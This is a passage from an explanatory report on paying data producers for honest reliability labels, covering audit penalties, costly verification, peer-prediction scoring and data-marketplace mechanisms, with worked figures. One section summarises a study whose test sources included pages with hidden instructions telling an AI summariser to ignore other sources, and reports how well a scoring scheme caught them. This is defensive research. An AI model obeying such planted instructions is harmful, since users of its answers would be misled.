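|---|---|---|
| 1% | $12,400 | $39,900 |
| 5% | $2,400 | $7,900 |
| 10% | $1,150 | $3,900 |
| 50% | $150 | $700 |
| 100% | $25 | $300 |

Even if the developer audits everything, it needs a penalty of $25, because the checker misses a fifth of the lies.

### When no penalty works

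A workable penalty exists only if the smallest one is no larger than the largest. Adding *g* to both limits simplifies the comparison to

*g* / (*ad*) ≤ (*g* − *c*) / (*af*)

and multiplying both sides by *af*/*g* gives

*f*/*d* ≤ 1 − *c*/*g*

The audit rate cancels out, so auditing more labels won't help a checker that fails this test. More audits increase honest producers' risk of being wrongly flagged by the same proportion as liars' risk of being caught. Here *f*/*d* is 0.125, well below the limit of 0.4, so the checker passes.

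*NewsBench* implies a *d* of about 0.77 and an *f* of about 0.27. The ratio *f*/*d* is then about 0.35, so an AI checker of that quality would only just pass. Fabricated evidence could easily make it fail. If *f* is 0.1, for example, the scheme fails if liars can push *d* below 0.25.

The condition also sets a minimum premium, *c* / (1 − *f*/*d*). For the health site this is $68.57 a series, or $13.71 an article, because the premium has to cover false alarms as well as the $12 for the editor. The developer in the earlier example could afford only $10 an article, so it could pay this premium only if the repairs themselves gave it extra value.

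The derivation assumes a single sale and a risk-neutral producer, one that cares only about its average gain. It also assumes that the producer knows the rates, can pay the penalty and gains nothing from the label outside the scheme, and that $60 of editing always makes a series reliable. If 5% of carefully edited series still deserve a low label, the checker will reject 13.5% of the careful site's audited labels, the same share as for the honest site in the previous section. The developer should then use 13.5% in place of *f* when working out what a careful site will accept.

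### Rare checks and large fines

Audits take work, but raising a fine takes almost none. Becker (1974, first published in 1968) used this reasoning in *Crime and Punishment* to argue that society can save on enforcement by catching fewer offenders and fining them more.

A developer can likewise audit labels less often if it raises the penalty. At the smallest penalty that deters lying, *F* + *g* = *g* / (*ad*), so halving the audit rate doubles the total that a caught liar loses. If an audit costs $50, a 5% audit rate costs the developer $2.50 a series. A 1% rate costs 50 cents and deters lying equally well, provided the penalty rises to $12,400. At either rate, false alarms cost careful sites an average of *g* × *f*/*d* = $12.50 a series.

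Many producers couldn't pay $12,400, however. If the most a producer can be made to pay is $500, the developer has to audit more:

*a* ≥ *g* / (*d*(*g* + *F*)) = $100 / (0.8 × $600) = 20.8%

So the audit rate must rise from 5% to about 21%, and the audit bill from $2.50 to about $10.40 a series.

Deterrence depends on whether a producer can pay the total penalties for all its false labels, not just the penalty for one. Suppose a site has $5,000 and the penalty is $2,400. Lying about one series gains it nothing on average. If it lies about 200, it should expect eight penalties, but it can pay only about two. It keeps $19,200 in premiums, loses its $5,000 and comes out $14,200 ahead. The developer can limit this gain by holding back payment until the audits are finished, by capping the number of high labels it accepts from a small site, or by asking for a deposit.

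Large, rare fines also frighten careful producers. At a 1% audit rate, one in a thousand honest labels would lead to a wrongful fine of $12,400. A big publisher can treat this as a running cost, but a lone blogger may reasonably refuse the risk. Duncan and Nolan study a similar problem in lending, where an audit may wrongly penalise an honest borrower. If audits are always accurate, the lender and borrower can agree on severe penalties and spend less on audits. When wrongful penalties are possible, an ordinary debt contract is often best.

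### Which labels to check

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied agreements in which only one party knows its income unless someone pays to verify it. His analysis helps explain ordinary debt, where the lender doesn't need to check borrowers who repay the fixed amount and investigates only those who say they can't. Similarly, nobody gains by labeling a good series as low reliability, so the developer can audit only the series labeled as high reliability.

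When labels earn different premiums, the audit rate should rise with the premium. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, use the example of students who report their own scores on a home exam. The teacher can make some of them retake it in class, and wants to do so as rarely as possible. If the retake always reveals the true score, the best rule has this form:

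audit rate = (*g* − *m*) / (*g* + *F*)

Here *m* is a minimum payment that everyone gets without an audit. With *m* = 0, the rule is the same as the condition above for a perfect checker. A higher *m* leaves less to gain from lying and so saves audits, but it pays unreliable producers for nothing. If the largest possible penalty is $300, the rates are:

| Premium for the stated label | Audit rate with no minimum payment | Audit rate if everyone gets at least $20 |
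|---|---|---|
| $20 | 6% | 0% |
| $50 | 14% | 9% |
| $100 | 25% | 20% |

Meir and colleagues design an audit rule that makes honesty a dominant strategy and never gives honest people less than they deserve. They prove that no other rule meeting these requirements can reduce both the number of audits and the amount people receive beyond what they deserve. For scores distributed like those on the SAT, a US college admissions test, auditing 20% of students would keep the average excess below 5% of the grade, even if the only punishment was a grade of zero.

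This rule fails if the checker makes mistakes, because some honest people get punished. The simplest replacement is to audit each person with a probability equal to the competence they claim, so a claim of 70% is audited 70% of the time, and to set the payments so that everyone faces a proper scoring rule on average. If competence is spread evenly from 0 to 100%, this means auditing half of all reports. Meir and colleagues can reduce the overpayment by allowing larger penalties, but they have no proof that their replacement rules are the best possible. They suspect that, without penalties, no rule is better than a mixture of auditing everyone and paying everyone the top rate.

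#### Random and targeted audits

The minimum audit rate has to hold for every producer, not just on average. If a developer never audits half of its sites and audits the other half 42% of the time, the average is still 21%, but sites in the first half risk no penalty for lying. Auditing only suspected producers raises the share of flagged labels that are really false, but it lets a site that knows it is above suspicion lie freely.

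It is safer to randomly audit every site at the minimum rate and add targeted audits for suspicious labels. The random audits also show how common false labels are, which a sample of suspicious cases would exaggerate.

#### Choosing a test for each label

The developer may also have several ways to check a label. *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2025) studies tests that catch lies only some of the time, such as the identity checks shops make before giving student discounts. It shows how to tell which test is best for a given claim.

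Suppose the developer can ask for an editor's notes or simply glance at an article's references:

| Test | Careful sites that pass | Careless sites that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Glance at references | 90% | 70% |
| Ask for notes | 80% | 20% |
| Ask for notes, then forgive half the failures at random | 90% | 60% |

Asking for notes is a more discerning test of whether a site is careful than the glance, even though the glance fails fewer careful sites. If the developer asks for notes and forgives half the failures at random, careful sites pass as often as they would with the glance, and fewer careless sites get through. Ball and Kattwinkel prove that a developer can achieve anything with the more discerning test that it could achieve with the less discerning one. If each label has a most discerning test, the developer can use that test whenever a producer claims the label. The best test for "an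 editor checked every dose" may be a request for notes, and the best test for "the drug cut deaths by 12%" may be a search for the trial.

In this model, anyone can fail a test on purpose and the tester can't tell. A health site can similarly claim to have lost its notes. If the developer treats lost notes as an inconclusive audit and still pays the premium, every careless site will make that claim.

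### Penalties other than fines

Some developers may be unable or unwilling to fine anyone. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) shows how an organisation can manage without fines when several candidates want the one prize it is offering, such as a grant or a job. Each candidate knows how much the organisation would gain by choosing them, and the organisation can pay to find out for certain whether a claim is true.

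The best approach is to name one favoured candidate and set a threshold. Suppose a developer wants one main supplier of health articles. Each site could be worth anything from $0 to $100,000 to it, all values are equally likely, and a check costs $8,000. The threshold works out at $32,000 after subtracting the cost of a check:

1. If every other site claims to be worth less than $40,000, the favoured site gets the contract unchecked.
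2. If another site claims more than that, the developer checks whichever site has made the highest claim, and gives it the contract if the claim is true.

A site gains nothing by lying, because it can't win through its own claim without passing a check. If the sites are otherwise alike, the developer should favour the one that is most expensive to check. The developer should also lean towards a site with better prospects or a less uncertain value. The drawback of saving on checks this way is that the favoured site sometimes wins when another was better.

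The scheme relies on perfect checks and a single prize. A developer that buys from hundreds of sites and has an imperfect checker can't deter lying just by withholding the premium, because with *F* = 0 the first penalty condition requires *ad* = 1. The developer would have to audit every label and catch every lie.

*Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) studies how an organisation should award a prize when the winner faces only a small penalty if their claim proves false. With few candidates, the organisation should pick the highest claim but limit how high and how low claims can go. With many, it should shortlist everyone above a threshold and some of those below, then draw the winner at random. A developer that can impose only small penalties could also cap claims, for example by making "95% or better" its top label, so that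 a site that deserves 95% has no reason to claim 99%.

#### Exclusion

Instead of collecting a fine, the developer can refuse for a time to pay premiums to a site caught mislabeling its data. With the original rates and the smallest deterrent penalty, an honest site makes $100 − $60 − $12.50 = $27.50 on each series, so losing the chance to sell about 87 series at the premium costs it as much as a $2,400 fine. Exclusion works on a blogger with no savings, but not on a site that plans to close or can return under a new name.

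The developer should exclude a site only after more than one flag. With *a* = 0.05 and *f* = 0.1, an honest site with 200 series has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. The developer could respond to a single flag by auditing the site more often, and exclude it only if it gets more flags than the checker's mistakes would explain.

#### Appeals

An appeal is a second check that only flagged producers request. Suppose appeals overturn 70% of wrongful flags and 10% of correct ones. Then *f* falls from 0.1 to 0.03 and *d* from 0.8 to 0.72. The smallest penalty that deters rises from $2,400 to about $2,680, but an honest site's average loss from false alarms falls from $12.50 to about $4.20 a series.

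An appeal helps only if it doesn't repeat the first check's mistakes. If appeals were free, producers who lied would appeal too, so the developer could charge a fee and refund it to producers who win.

### Keeping up audits when everyone seems honest

If the penalty deters lying, audits will find almost no lies, and the developer will want to stop paying for them. Producers who expect the audits to stop have no reason to be honest.

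Suppose an audit costs $50 and catching a false label is worth $250 to the developer, including the premium it gets back. The developer gains nothing from wrongful flags. If a share *s* of high labels is false, an audit is worth 0.8 × *s* × $250 on average, which covers its cost only when *s* is at least 25%. Without a binding promise to audit, the share of high labels that are false can therefore settle at about 25%. If the share were lower, the developer would stop auditing, and if it were higher, the developer would audit everything.

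Letting the developer keep the fines would restore its interest in auditing, but it would then profit from accusing honest sites. With a $500 penalty, each wrongful flag would bring it $600. When every producer is honest, the average audit would earn 0.1 × $600 = $60 and cost $50, and a worse checker would increase the profit. The fines should go to someone else, perhaps a fund that pays for appeals.

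Ben-Porath and colleagues, like Ball and Kattwinkel, assume that whoever runs the checks can commit to the rules in advance. A developer could commit by writing a minimum number of audits into its contracts and paying an outside auditor before any labels arrive. A public random draw would let producers confirm that the auditor is not skipping anyone. The auditor could also plant some false labels to show producers that it is still checking and how many of the planted labels it catches.

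### Evidence from taxes and traffic

Tax returns offer some of the best evidence on self-reports under audit. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment with over 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the other half. The next year, it sent randomly chosen people in both groups letters threatening an audit.

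Taxpayers hid almost none of the income that employers, banks or others also reported to the tax authority, but they hid roughly 40% of the income that only they themselves reported. Earlier audits and threatening letters made people report more of this self-reported income. They had no effect on income that others also reported, since people already reported nearly all of it.

A reliability label is closest to income that only the taxpayer reports, so the result supports auditing. It also suggests that matching labels against outside records would do more than auditing them slightly more often. Suppose software could compare 95% of labels with a trial registry and catch 95% of the false ones among them. A penalty of about $11 would then deter lying about a series with a $100 premium. This could work for statements such as the number of patients in a trial, but registries don't record whether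 an article's medical advice is sound. The tax authority can also enforce its penalties by law, which makes them much easier to collect than a developer's.

The experiment didn't compare different fines. *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection in a Series of Experiments* (Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote, 2001) looked at drivers who run red lights. Violations fell sharply when the fine rose and also when drivers were more likely to be caught. Drivers with criminal records ran more red lights, but responded to higher fines as much as other drivers did. This supports using both fines and audits, although a driver deciding whether to brake is in a very different situation from a publisher deciding how to label 200 series.

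### Penalties for false labels on web pages

Search engines have run something closer to a labelling scheme for years. Site owners can add structured data to their pages, which is code that labels the content for search engines as a recipe, a review or an event, for example. Google may then show a more eye-catching search result with stars, dates or pictures. Because these labels bring site owners attention, they have a reason to exaggerate.

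In early 2014, Google began notifying sites that it had penalised them for "spammy structured markup". Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Sends Manual Actions For Rich Snippet Spam & Spammy Structured Markup* (2014) quotes a notice whose examples include labelling content that visitors can't see. According to Search Engine Land's *Google's Latest Manual Action Penalty*, Google had recently raised its standards and so removed 15% of the enhanced search results that structured markup produces.

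Google penalizes a site by turning off its enhanced results "until we are sure that we can trust them", John Mueller of Google said, according to Search Engine Roundtable. Google confirmed in 2022 that the site keeps its ordinary place in the rankings, but Search Engine Roundtable (2022) also quotes Google spokesman Danny Sullivan warning that a site with spammy labels may be breaking other rules that do affect ranking.

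A site can lose the benefit of all its labels for using one kind falsely. In *A reminder about event markup* (2017), Google warned publishers who had labelled coupons and vouchers as events that it might disable structured data for their whole site. This penalty is larger for larger sites, and Google doesn't have to collect any money.

Google's experience shows that a large platform can run such penalties, but not how well they deter false labels, because Google has not published its audit rate, its error rates or the penalties' effect. Publishers were still passing off coupons as events more than three years after the penalties began. These lies are unusually easy to catch, since anyone can open the page and see that it offers a coupon.

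If a developer copied the whole-site penalty, a single flag would cost a site all its premiums. A careful health site with 200 series has a 37% chance of avoiding any false alarms, so it would expect to earn about $7,300 in premiums but spend $12,000 on editing. For the site to break even, the developer would have to cut the checker's false alarm rate from the example's 0.1 to about 0.05, or take away all the premiums only after repeated flags.

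## Paying for agreement when nothing can be checked

Audits deter false labels only if a checker can tell which labels are false. For many claims nobody can, for instance because no relevant trial exists. If the developer knows several producers with some knowledge of the same claim, it can still pay each one according to how its label compares with the others', a method called peer prediction.

### Why paying for plain agreement fails

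Suppose the developer asks two health sites whether each of 100 claims about drugs is right or wrong. Seventy of the claims are right. The first site's editor judges nine claims in ten correctly and the second site's editor eight in ten, and their mistakes are independent. The developer pays each site $1 for every claim on which their answers match.

If both sites answer honestly, they match on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the claims. If both say "right" about everything, they match on all 100 and don't need the editors. Both strategies are equilibria, but always saying "right" pays the sites more.

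When errors are rare, honesty may not be an equilibrium. Suppose 95% of the claims are right. If the first site's editor concludes that a claim is wrong, the editor is still about twice as likely to be mistaken as correct. An honest rival has a 61% chance of saying "right", so the first site earns more by hiding its editor's conclusion. The scheme then suppresses warnings, which are the answers the developer most needs.

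### Subtracting agreement on unrelated claims

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, showed how to remove the reward for saying what everyone says. The developer pays a site when its answer matches its rival's on the same claim, and deducts the same amount when the site's answer on a second claim matches the rival's answer on a third. A site that says "right" about everything matches its rival as often on different claims as on the same one, so the deductions cancel its earnings.

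With the two editors above and 70% of claims right, the average scores per claim are:

| What the sites do | Matches on the same claim | Matches on unrelated claims | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answer honestly | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| The first reverses a fifth of its answers | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| The first always says "right", the second is honest | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Both always say "right" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
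| Both reverse every answer | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.20 |

The last row shows a weakness that the Gram determinant score also has. It is less worrying here because sites that reverse every answer still have to pay their editors and earn no more than honest sites.

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) corrects for popular answers differently. Each participant gives an answer and predicts how common each answer will be. An answer earns more if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose 30% of sites call a claim exaggerated, when the typical prediction was 15%. That answer earns ln(0.30 ÷ 0.15) = 0.69, while the majority's answer earns ln(0.70 ÷ 0.85) = −0.19. Participants can expect to earn the most by answering honestly, because people who hold a view tend to think it is more common than others do, so they expect the crowd to underestimate it. The method can reward a minority, but it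 needs predictions from every producer, and the original version needs a large crowd.

### Google's scheme for web sources

The closest thing to peer prediction for training text comes from Google Research. Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, designed a scheme for AI answers that draw on several web pages. They pay no money. A page's reward is to appear in the answer. For each user question, the scheme works as follows:

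1. A search retrieves a set of pages, and the software splits them at random into two groups.
2. A language model summarises each group and breaks the summary into single claims. The claims from one group serve to judge the pages in the other, so no page can influence the claims on which it is judged.
3. The model decides whether each page supports each claim, contradicts it or takes no position.
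4. Each page gets a score for matching other pages on the same claims, minus its matches on unrelated claims.
5. The model writes the final answer using only the pages that score above a threshold.

The expected score from comparing two pages is

2π(1 − π) × both pages' coverage × both pages' informativeness

Here π is the share of claims that are true. Coverage is the share of claims on which a page takes a position. Informativeness is the chance that the page supports a true claim minus the chance that it supports a false one. An editor who is right nine times in ten has an informativeness of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and one who is right eight times in ten has 0.6. With π = 0.7 and full coverage, an honest page earns 0.42 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.20, as in the table. Reversing a fifth of the page's positions cuts its informativeness from 0.8 to 0.48 and its score to 0.12. A page that supports every claim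 has an informativeness of zero and earns nothing.

Some honest pages would also score poorly under this formula. If each page covers only half of the claims, the score for honesty falls to a quarter of its earlier value, or 0.05. If the pages cover every claim but 95% of the claims are true, the score is about 0.046. Jiang and colleagues set the threshold at 0.06 in their main experiments, so both kinds of honest page would usually fall below it. They suggest adjusting the threshold to the subject, which a developer would have to do.

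#### How strong the guarantee is

Jiang and colleagues prove that honesty is a dominant strategy if a page's chance of inclusion rises linearly with its score and inclusion is worth enough to justify the effort of checking. But the proof assumes that the other pages are informative on average. If the others all support everything, an honest page also scores zero. The result is stronger than an ordinary truthful equilibrium because it allows a few of the others to lie, but it doesn't guarantee that honesty is the best strategy whatever the others do.

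With a fixed threshold, the guarantee also requires many claims, because a dishonest page can pass the threshold by luck. Jiang and colleagues give a formula for how many are enough. Suppose the developer wants to deter the first site from reversing a fifth of its answers, and will tolerate a possible gain from doing so of up to 1% of the value of inclusion. The formula then gives about 14,700 independent claims. This bound is cautious, and fewer would probably be enough, but a summary of a few web pages contains nowhere near 14,700.

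#### Results on false and colluding sources

The main tests used questions from two standard collections, Natural Questions and ClashEval. A language model wrote seven sources for each question. Four were faithful paraphrases of a correct passage and one was a correct but very short answer. The other two gave a wrong answer, and one of these also contained hidden instructions telling the summariser to ignore the other sources. A small, cheap model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, ran the scheme. Jiang and colleagues also tried 43 questions with real web pages, after adding hidden instructions to one inaccurate page for each question. The share of correct answers was:

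| How the model wrote the answer | Natural Questions | ClashEval | Real web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| From all the sources | 25.1% | 15.6% | 46.3% |
| With an instruction to keep only majority claims | 27.5% | 30.2% | 29.3% |
| From claims that most sources supported | 38.6% | 38.4% | 46.3% |
| From sources above the score threshold | 72.3% | 77.1% | 65.9% |

These are large gains, and they cost about seven cents a question. But the four faithful sources agreed because they all paraphrased one passage, and they would have agreed just as well if that passage had been wrong. The scheme also tended to exclude a correct source because it was short. That source averaged 0.04 on Natural Questions and 0.05 on ClashEval, both below the threshold.

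On real pages, the scores separated true from false much less clearly. Accurate pages averaged between 0.049 and 0.065, deceptive pages 0.047, and pages with hidden instructions 0.021. The scheme was good at spotting hijacking attempts but barely distinguished plausible falsehoods from the truth. The sample was small, and a recheck found that about 23% of the accuracy labels were doubtful.

In another test, four colluding sources contradicted every claim. Scoring by simple majority rated the colluders highest, at over 0.9, and 9.5% of the answers were correct. Under the new scheme, the colluders scored below 0.001 and the truthful sources about 0.03, and 74.2% of answers were correct. Jiang and colleagues had lowered the threshold from 0.06 to 0.01 for this test. At the usual threshold, the truthful sources would typically have scored below it too.

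These colluders were also the easiest kind to catch, because the deduction was designed for sources that give the same answer to everything. The deduction would not cancel the agreement of colluders who all told the same detailed false story, because they would support some claims and contradict others.

No real author has responded to the scheme. Language models wrote most of the sources, and the people who wrote the real pages didn't know anyone would score their work. When the researchers simulated a truthful source that reversed more and more of its positions, its score fell steadily. This confirms the formula but is little evidence of what publishers would do.

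A developer buying training data could set payments with the same steps, comparing articles from different sites about the same drug. The steps wouldn't work for an article on a subject that no other site covers. The developer would also have to keep "takes no position" separate from "contradicts", as Google's scheme does, so that a site doesn't lose money for reporting something new.

### Comparing whole datasets

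Some producers sell tables of measurements instead of articles, and researchers have adapted peer prediction to this kind of data. The mathematical results are stronger than those for text, but they depend on knowing how the measurements arise.

#### Paying for what one dataset reveals about another

*Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction* (Chen, Shen and Zheng, 2020) proposes paying each provider according to the mutual information between its data and everyone else's, which measures how much one helps predict the other. Manipulating a dataset can't add information about the others' data, so it can only lower the expected payment.

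For example, two clinics have data on whether a drug works, and beforehand both possibilities are equally likely. The first clinic's data make it 80% likely that the drug works. The second clinic's data will point the right way nine times in ten. The developer uses the first clinic's data to predict the second's, and pays the logarithm of how much better the prediction is than it would have been without them:

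| What the first clinic's submitted data suggest | Expected payment |
|---|---|
| 80% likely to work (honest) | 0.12 |
| 99% likely to work (exaggerated) | 0.03 |
| 50% (no information) | 0 |

This is the logarithmic scoring rule again, with the second clinic's data taking the place of the checker's verdict.

The basic guarantee, that nobody gains by lying, is weak because a constant payment would also meet it. Chen, Shen and Zheng therefore add a requirement they call sensitivity, under which a provider must expect to earn strictly less if its data lead to a wrong conclusion. They achieve this for some kinds of data, but a clinic could still alter its records in ways that leave the conclusion unchanged.

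They also assume that the datasets are related only through the quantity under study, that the developer can calculate what each dataset implies about it, and that nobody can submit data under two names. If both clinics used the same faulty blood test, the first assumption would fail. The second would be very hard to meet for news articles, because the developer would need a trusted model of how the truth about a drug affects what journalists write about it.

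#### Comparing the shape of the data

Clinton, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing*, need fewer assumptions about the data. Their method resembles a statistical test of whether two samples come from the same source. Suppose several clinics submit blood pressure readings:

1. The developer picks one reading at random from the other clinics, say 130.
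2. It calculates what share of the other clinics' remaining readings are at or below 130, say 60%.
3. It uses the first clinic's readings to predict that share, say 57%.
4. The clinic's loss is the squared difference, 0.03² = 0.0009. A lower loss earns a higher reward.

The developer already makes the best possible prediction from whatever data the clinic submits, so the clinic can't improve the prediction by tampering with the data. Honesty is an equilibrium because, if the others are honest, the clinic can do no better than to be honest too. In that case, submitting more real data lowers the expected loss.

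The exact version requires the developer to state in advance how likely different patterns of data are. A simpler version doesn't, but it makes honesty only approximately the best choice, though the approximation improves as the amount of data grows. For text or images, the developer first converts each item into numbers that describe its features. In experiments that included language and image data, Clinton and colleagues found that padding a dataset with items from a generative model led to larger losses than submitting the real data.

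The method could help a developer detect a site that fills its archive with machine-written articles. It probably wouldn't detect one wrong dose in a genuine article, because the error barely changes the article's features. It also assumes that everyone's data come from the same distribution, so an honest site that specialises in rare diseases might look like a fabricator.

#### Why no dominant strategy is possible without an outside source

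The market for estimating an average, which the first section described, also works by comparison. Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Data Contributions in a Marketplace for Mean Estimation*, deduct an amount proportional to the squared gap between two contributors' averages. They choose the deduction so that collecting the requested amount of data is cheapest. If the broker asks for *N* data points at a cost of *c* each and the contributor collects *n* real ones, its cost plus the part of the expected deduction that it controls is

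*c* × *n* + *c* × *N*² / *n*

With *N* = 100 and *c* = $1, collecting 100 points costs the contributor $200 in all. Collecting 50 and inventing the rest costs $250, and so does collecting 200. These totals hold if the other contributor is honest.

That assumption is unavoidable because, as shown earlier, anyone with a dominant strategy in this market collects no data. In their proof, Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy suppose that contributors judge each strategy by its worst case, since nobody knows the true average. Under that rule, if the others collect no data, a contributor earns at least as much by inventing numbers as they could be sure of earning with real data.

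The same argument applies to labels. If every other site labels its articles without reading them, the developer has nothing to compare a careful site's labels with.

### A claim of dominant-strategy truthfulness for language-model data

*Designing DSIC Mechanisms for Data Sharing* (Ayyoubzadeh, Shahnazari and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict that proof. ("DSIC" stands for dominant-strategy incentive-compatible.) It proposes an auction in which producers sell data for training language models. One stated goal is that every producer does best by handing over its full, unaltered and highest-quality dataset, whatever the others do.

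The formal definition is much narrower. It says that no producer gains by misstating what sharing its data costs. The developer measures everything else itself. It gives each dataset a quality score, estimates how much the data would improve the model and ranks producers by

stated cost ÷ (quality score × estimated improvement)

The mechanism buys from the producers with the lowest figures until its budget runs out, and pays each one the highest price at which it would still have been chosen. A producer that overstates its cost can't raise this price and may lose the sale. This is a well-known way to get producers to state their costs honestly, and it doesn't conflict with the impossibility proof, which is about getting them to report data honestly.

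The auction does not solve the main problem for reliability labels. Its quality score measures cleanliness, diversity, novelty and the richness of the metadata, and a well-formatted falsehood can score well on all four. A site that doubled its score through better formatting would halve the figure used to rank it without correcting any claims. The estimate of improvement is more relevant, but it has the same weaknesses as influence payments and requires test questions whose answers the developer trusts. The impossibility proof no longer applies if the developer has an outside source of trusted answers. Without one, a guarantee about prices does not help the developer determine whether the text is true.

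### Adding fairness

The payments described so far compare each producer with the rest, and don't necessarily pay more to those who contribute more. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (Sim, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme meant to do so while also encouraging truthfulness. It applies to Bayesian models, which start with a probability for each possible explanation and update it as data arrive.

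The developer keeps a hidden set of test data and values any group of producers by how much their combined data improve predictions of the test data. It pays each producer the average value it adds to all the groups it could join. The best-known version of this average is the Shapley value. Suppose sites A and B hold the same trial data, worth $6, and site C holds different data, also worth $6. Together the three are worth $12. A and B get $3 each, because either one adds nothing if the other has already joined, and C gets $6. Valuing each site separately would have paid each of them $6.

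If the other producers are honest and everyone agrees on the statistical model, each producer gets the highest expected payment by being honest. The test data must stay hidden, or a producer could discard whatever doesn't help with that data.

If the developer has no test data, it can set aside part of each producer's data and use it to test only the other producers. When Sim and colleagues included a producer's own part in its test, the producer could raise its payment by making its two parts fit each other. Leaving that part out keeps honesty an equilibrium but makes payments somewhat less fair, because two equally useful producers face different tests and may receive different amounts.

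In the main experiments, one of three data sources tried five tricks:

- withholding half of its data
- submitting three copies of everything
- adding noise to the outcomes
- adding noise to the measurements
- adding mislabelled invented data

On every dataset, sources earned the most by reporting honestly, with or without hidden test data, unless the researchers added enough noise to the test data. Withholding data or adding noise to it could then pay more, because the resulting model was less confident and lost less when its predictions didn't match the noisy test data. Without separate test data, one source's invented data also lowered the others' payments, so a site could use the scheme to hurt its rivals.

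The data were small tables, such as 990 patient records for predicting heart disease, and blood cell images that the researchers had reduced to 50 numbers each. Language models don't update probabilities in this way, and Sim and colleagues leave other kinds of model to future work.

### What happens when people play

Honesty in equilibrium is stable only once everyone is honest, and people may not get there. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014), people played a repeated online game with peer-prediction payments and learned to coordinate on answers that revealed nothing. They did so even in versions of the game that removed some of the uninformative equilibria or made them less attractive. Without the peer-prediction payments, most players were consistently truthful.

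Players gained nothing by lying in that last version, so it doesn't show that a health site would be honest with $20 an article at stake. But it shows that people who would otherwise have told the truth can learn to coordinate when they are paid for agreement. The game used an older method, without the deduction for unrelated claims that makes blanket answers much less profitable.

Sim and colleagues argue that producers will settle on honesty under their scheme because, with the Shapley value, the total payment is highest when everyone is honest, and because honesty is easier to agree on than any particular lie. The first reason relies on the hidden test data. The second fits poorly with the 2014 experiment, in which honesty was not the obvious choice.

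### When sites share the same mistakes

The deduction for unrelated claims removes the reward for blanket answers but not for copying. Suppose both health sites dismiss their editors and go by what the drug company's press releases imply, which is correct for 75% of true claims and 75% of false ones. The sites then always match when they label the same claim. Each says "right" 60% of the time, so their labels on unrelated claims match 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. Each site scores 1 − 0.52 = 0.48, more than twice the 0.20 it earned by checking.

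Neither site would want to start checking again. If the first site brought back its editor while the second kept copying, the first site's score would fall to 0.42 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.17.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, show that this problem is general. Whenever people can coordinate on an easy-to-get signal about the thing they are judging, peer prediction has equilibria in which they skip the harder work of evaluating it. Health sites have many such signals, including press releases, agency reports and answers from the same AI model.

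Jiang and colleagues reply that software can remove near-duplicates before scoring. This catches copied text, but two writers can repeat the same error in different words. The developer could also trace each article's sources and count all articles based on one press release as a single source. That is sensible, but it would give some sites a reason to hide where their information came from.

### The lone expert who is right

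Suppose four sites rely on the press releases, while a fifth reads every trial and is always right. The fifth site is compared only with copiers, so it scores 0.42 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.21. The copiers are mostly compared with one another and score about 0.41, even though they are less reliable.

Jiang and colleagues have two answers. First, a page loses nothing by adding a claim that other pages don't mention, because the model records that those pages take no position. This protects an expert who reports something new, but not one who contradicts the rest. Second, if ten sources say one thing and one says the opposite, a developer who knows nothing else has no reason to believe the dissenting source. Jiang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to comparisons with reputable sources.

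Giving more weight to comparisons with the expert narrows the gap, but copiers still score higher. If those comparisons count ten times as much as comparisons with a copier, each copier's score falls to about 0.27, while the expert's stays at 0.21 because the expert still has only copiers to match. The developer would have to reward reputation directly, which requires some record of who was right in the past.

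### Two cut-offs that weaken the guarantees

Most peer-prediction schemes promise that honesty gives the highest average score. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, point out that this may not be enough if the reward depends on passing a cut-off. One of their examples is the peer truth serum, a method that pays more for matching on a rarer answer. Suppose 30% of answers are "wrong" and 70% are "right". A match on "wrong" pays 1 ÷ 0.3 = $3.33, and a match on "right" pays 1 ÷ 0.7 = $1.43. If two honest sites both say "wrong" about 20% of claims and both say "right" about 60%, the options compare as follows:

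| Strategy | Average payment per claim | Chance of more than $3 on one claim |
|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly | $1.52 | 20% |
| Always say "wrong" | $1.00 | 30% |

Honest answers score higher on average, but a site that receives a bonus only for scoring more than $3 has the best chance of getting it by always saying "wrong". Averaging over many claims reduces this problem, which is why the number of claims matters so much for Google's threshold.

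A developer can avoid it by paying in chances of winning a fixed prize, as the experiment with students in Pittsburgh did. But luck then hides much of the difference between careful and careless producers. Zhang and colleagues recover part of that difference by splitting the claims into groups and holding a separate lottery for each. For yes-or-no answers, they also propose fixing in advance how many of each answer a producer may give. If a site answers "right" 80 times when the limit is 60, the software changes 20 of those answers, chosen at random, so the site gains nothing by overusing the popular answer.

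The other cut-off separates the two labels, "high" and "low". An editor's opinion of an article falls somewhere on a scale. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) examines what happens when people have to turn such graded opinions into two labels.

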